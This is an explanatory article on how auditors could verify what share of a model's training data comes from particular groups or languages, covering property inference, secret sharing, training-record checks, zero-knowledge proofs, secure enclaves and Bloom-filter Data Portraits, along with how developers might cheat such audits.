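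Training a model with differential privacy doesn't conceal the proportions of different groups in its training data either. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) expect property inference to work better on such models, as long as the auditor knows the privacy settings.

### Proving that a share meets a requirement

Attestation could let a developer keep the exact share secret while proving a weaker claim, such as that women make up between 40% and 60% of the records. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their data mixtures, but typically make general claims that nobody can check.

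Duddu and colleagues say such a proof must show that the dataset has the required share and that the developer trained the model on that dataset. They compare two methods and then combine them.

Property inference with the developer's help takes less computation. The developer gives the model's weights to the verifier, such as a regulator or a customer. The verifier uses comparison models to train a classifier to predict, from the first layer of weights, whether a model meets the requirement. Training 1,000 comparison models took less than three hours on one graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of models meeting the requirement that the classifier accepted when it also wrongly accepted 5% of those that didn't. In most cases the requirement allowed a deviation of ten percentage points either way.

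| Required share of women | Income predicted from census records | Age predicted from hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 30% | 23% | 99% |
| 40% | 12% | 87% |
| 50% | 13% | 53% |
| 60% | 15% | 39% |
| 70% | 12% | 98% |
| 80% | 59% | 95% |

A developer with balanced census data would fail this test about seven times in eight. A developer could also cheat by making small changes to the model's first layer and retraining the other layers. With X-rays and a required share of 50%, this trick fooled the original classifier every time. Training the classifier on altered models stopped the trick in most of the X-ray tests, but with census data and a required share of 70%, the classifier still accepted 35% of the altered models.

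The more reliable method uses secret sharing. The developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking parts and sends them to two servers run by different companies. Suppose the dataset has one woman, recorded as 1, and one man, recorded as 0, and all sums wrap around at 100. The developer might split the 1 into 37 and 64, and the 0 into 82 and 18. One server adds 37 and 82 to get 19, and the other adds 64 and 18 to get 82. Neither server can work out the number of women from its own total, but the two totals add up to 101, which wraps around to 1, the correct count.

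The servers use the same principle to compare the share with the requirement and then to train the model on the hidden data, so the count describes the data the model was trained on. The result is exact, with no false acceptances or rejections, as long as the servers follow the protocol and don't pool their parts. Checking the share required only 0.01 gigabytes of communication, while training required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes. Those figures are for tiny three-layer networks, and a large language model would be far too big for the method.

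Duddu and colleagues suggest saving money by starting with the classifier and letting rejected developers appeal to the cryptographic method. This works well for a requirement of 20% or 80% in the X-ray data. With balanced census data, most honest developers would have to appeal, so this would save little.

A pass-or-fail answer reveals less about a group's share of the data than a noisy count does, but only if the verifier can't keep asking questions. Ten well-chosen questions about whether the share is above some threshold would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The verifier and the developer therefore have to agree on the requirement beforehand, which gives the developer a say in what counts as representative.

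The labels are another weak point. Each record in the census data already includes the person's sex, but web pages don't come with a reliable language label, so the proof would have to include the software that assigns one. Otherwise a developer could label English pages as Swahili, and the servers would add up the wrong labels.

### Checking which data trained a model

A verifier who is allowed to see the data still has to check that the developer used it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a full training record, including the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The verifier then looks for signs that the record is false.

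One test relies on short-term memory. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. For a document d, the verifier calculates

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

at several checkpoints. If the record is honest, memorisation of the documents in each stretch of training should, on average, peak at the checkpoint that immediately follows. The verifier needs to check only about 1% of the documents.

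Another safeguard stops the developer from inventing a different dataset later. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the whole dataset, a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. This code determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training documents. A different dataset would give a different order, which would not match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

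Finally, the verifier can repeat a few stretches of training and compare the resulting weights with those in the record. This check is the most reliable but requires the most computation. Without it, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also studied Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. They simulated a developer who secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one of the 18 stretches of training. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because the verifier can test only documents that the developer has declared. But the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating that stretch of training exposed the added code.

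An auditor of representation has most reason to fear large omissions of this kind. Suppose a developer declares 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% are Swahili, but also trained the model on another 10 trillion tokens of English. Swahili's true share is then 0.05%. The hidden text would affect most of the training run, so a verifier who reran a few randomly chosen segments of it would probably detect the omission.

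A developer could also pad the record with Swahili documents that it never used. Choi and colleagues could detect missing data when it made up 5% of a stretch, far more than most languages' share of a corpus. A verifier could run the memorisation test on the Swahili documents alone instead of on a random 1%, though nobody has reported trying this. Documents the model never trained on should then stand out.

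The method catches only relatively large deceptions, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't fixed in advance. Its main drawback is that the verifier sees everything the developer wants to protect. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which discusses similar checks for a public trust that would license data to developers, says companies will probably be reluctant to reveal such records for commercial reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

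### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. It convinces a verifier that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else, so a developer could prove what share of the data is Swahili and that the training run was done correctly, without showing any documents. Unlike secret sharing between two servers, one proof can convince any number of verifiers.

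The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported one of the first practical proofs of training for a deep neural network. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, it took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues studied, which is tiny by current standards, took 18,000 steps. Even if each of those steps took only 15 minutes to prove, the full proof would take more than six months.

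*ZKPROV* (2025) avoids most of this computation by not proving every training step. It proves that a language model is linked to a dataset that an authority has signed, without revealing the data. This is much more practical than proving the whole training run but gives weaker assurance, and an auditor would still need someone to count the languages in the signed dataset.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer with a secret key built into the chip, as OpenMined explains. Outsiders can encrypt data so that only this chip can read it, and the chip can produce a signed hash of the software it is running. An auditor and a developer could agree on a counting program, load it into an enclave, and check that the answer came from that program. *Laminator* (2025), by Duddu and other researchers, uses such hardware to produce verifiable statements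 about a model's training data and how it was trained.

An enclave can run counts on a large corpus at close to normal speed because it works on unencrypted data inside the chip. The counts don't show whether the developer loaded the corpus used for training, unless the training run also takes place inside enclaves or the developer committed to a hash of the data before training.

The auditor must also trust the chip, which normally sits in a building that the developer controls or rents. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The risk is minor for a customer renting a computer in a well-guarded data centre, but more serious in an audit, because the developer being audited may have physical access to the server. Using an independent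 data centre would reduce the risk, if the developer were willing to send its corpus there.

### Data Portraits

A simpler idea is to publish a fingerprint of the corpus that anyone can search. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) build one with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. They cut the corpus into 50-character strings, use several hash functions to pick positions in the row for each string, and set the bits there to 1. To look up a string, a user checks whether the bits at all its positions are 1. If any bit is 0, the string was not recorded.

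The fingerprint of the Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes, takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the original. Building it took 12 hours on one machine. About one in 1,000 strings that are not in the corpus triggers a false alarm, because other strings happen to have set the same bits.

That rate is low for a single string, but an article of 3,000 characters contains 2,951 overlapping strings of 50 characters, so an auditor should expect about three false hits even if the corpus doesn't include the article. A genuine match produces about 59 hits, one every 50 characters, and such a chain is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. Small edits remove only a few of these hits, but the fingerprint can't detect a translation or a paraphrase.

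An auditor with archives of French and Breton newspapers could therefore find out almost exactly how much of each a developer had collected, without membership tests or comparison models. The auditor would choose the texts and could publish the results without asking anyone.

A Data Portrait does not count copies. Once a string has set its bits, further copies leave the fingerprint unchanged, so it would not show whether the developer had repeated all its Breton text. *Model See, Model Do* (2026), which used Data Portraits to look for buggy code in a public collection, notes that the method underestimates duplicates.

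The auditor can still set an upper limit on an archive's share of the corpus by combining the fingerprint with other evidence. Suppose an archive holds 200 million tokens of Breton, and 60% of it, or 120 million tokens, appears in the fingerprint. If the developer's public summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, this material makes up less than 0.0012% of the corpus, unless the developer repeated it. The limit would not cover Breton text from other sources, such as licensed books or synthetic text.

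*StarCoder* (2023) published a 26-gigabyte fingerprint of its training data. Marone and Van Durme point out that companies with secret data could do the same, since the fingerprint contains only hashes of some strings. To reconstruct a document from it, someone would have to guess 50 characters at a time.

Users would have to trust that the company's fingerprint was complete. Outsiders could partly check this, because the developer would have to explain why a model recited a long passage that was missing from the fingerprint. The greater obstacle is that a fingerprint that lets auditors look up Breton newspapers would also let novelists look up their books and rivals test which websites and archives the company had used.
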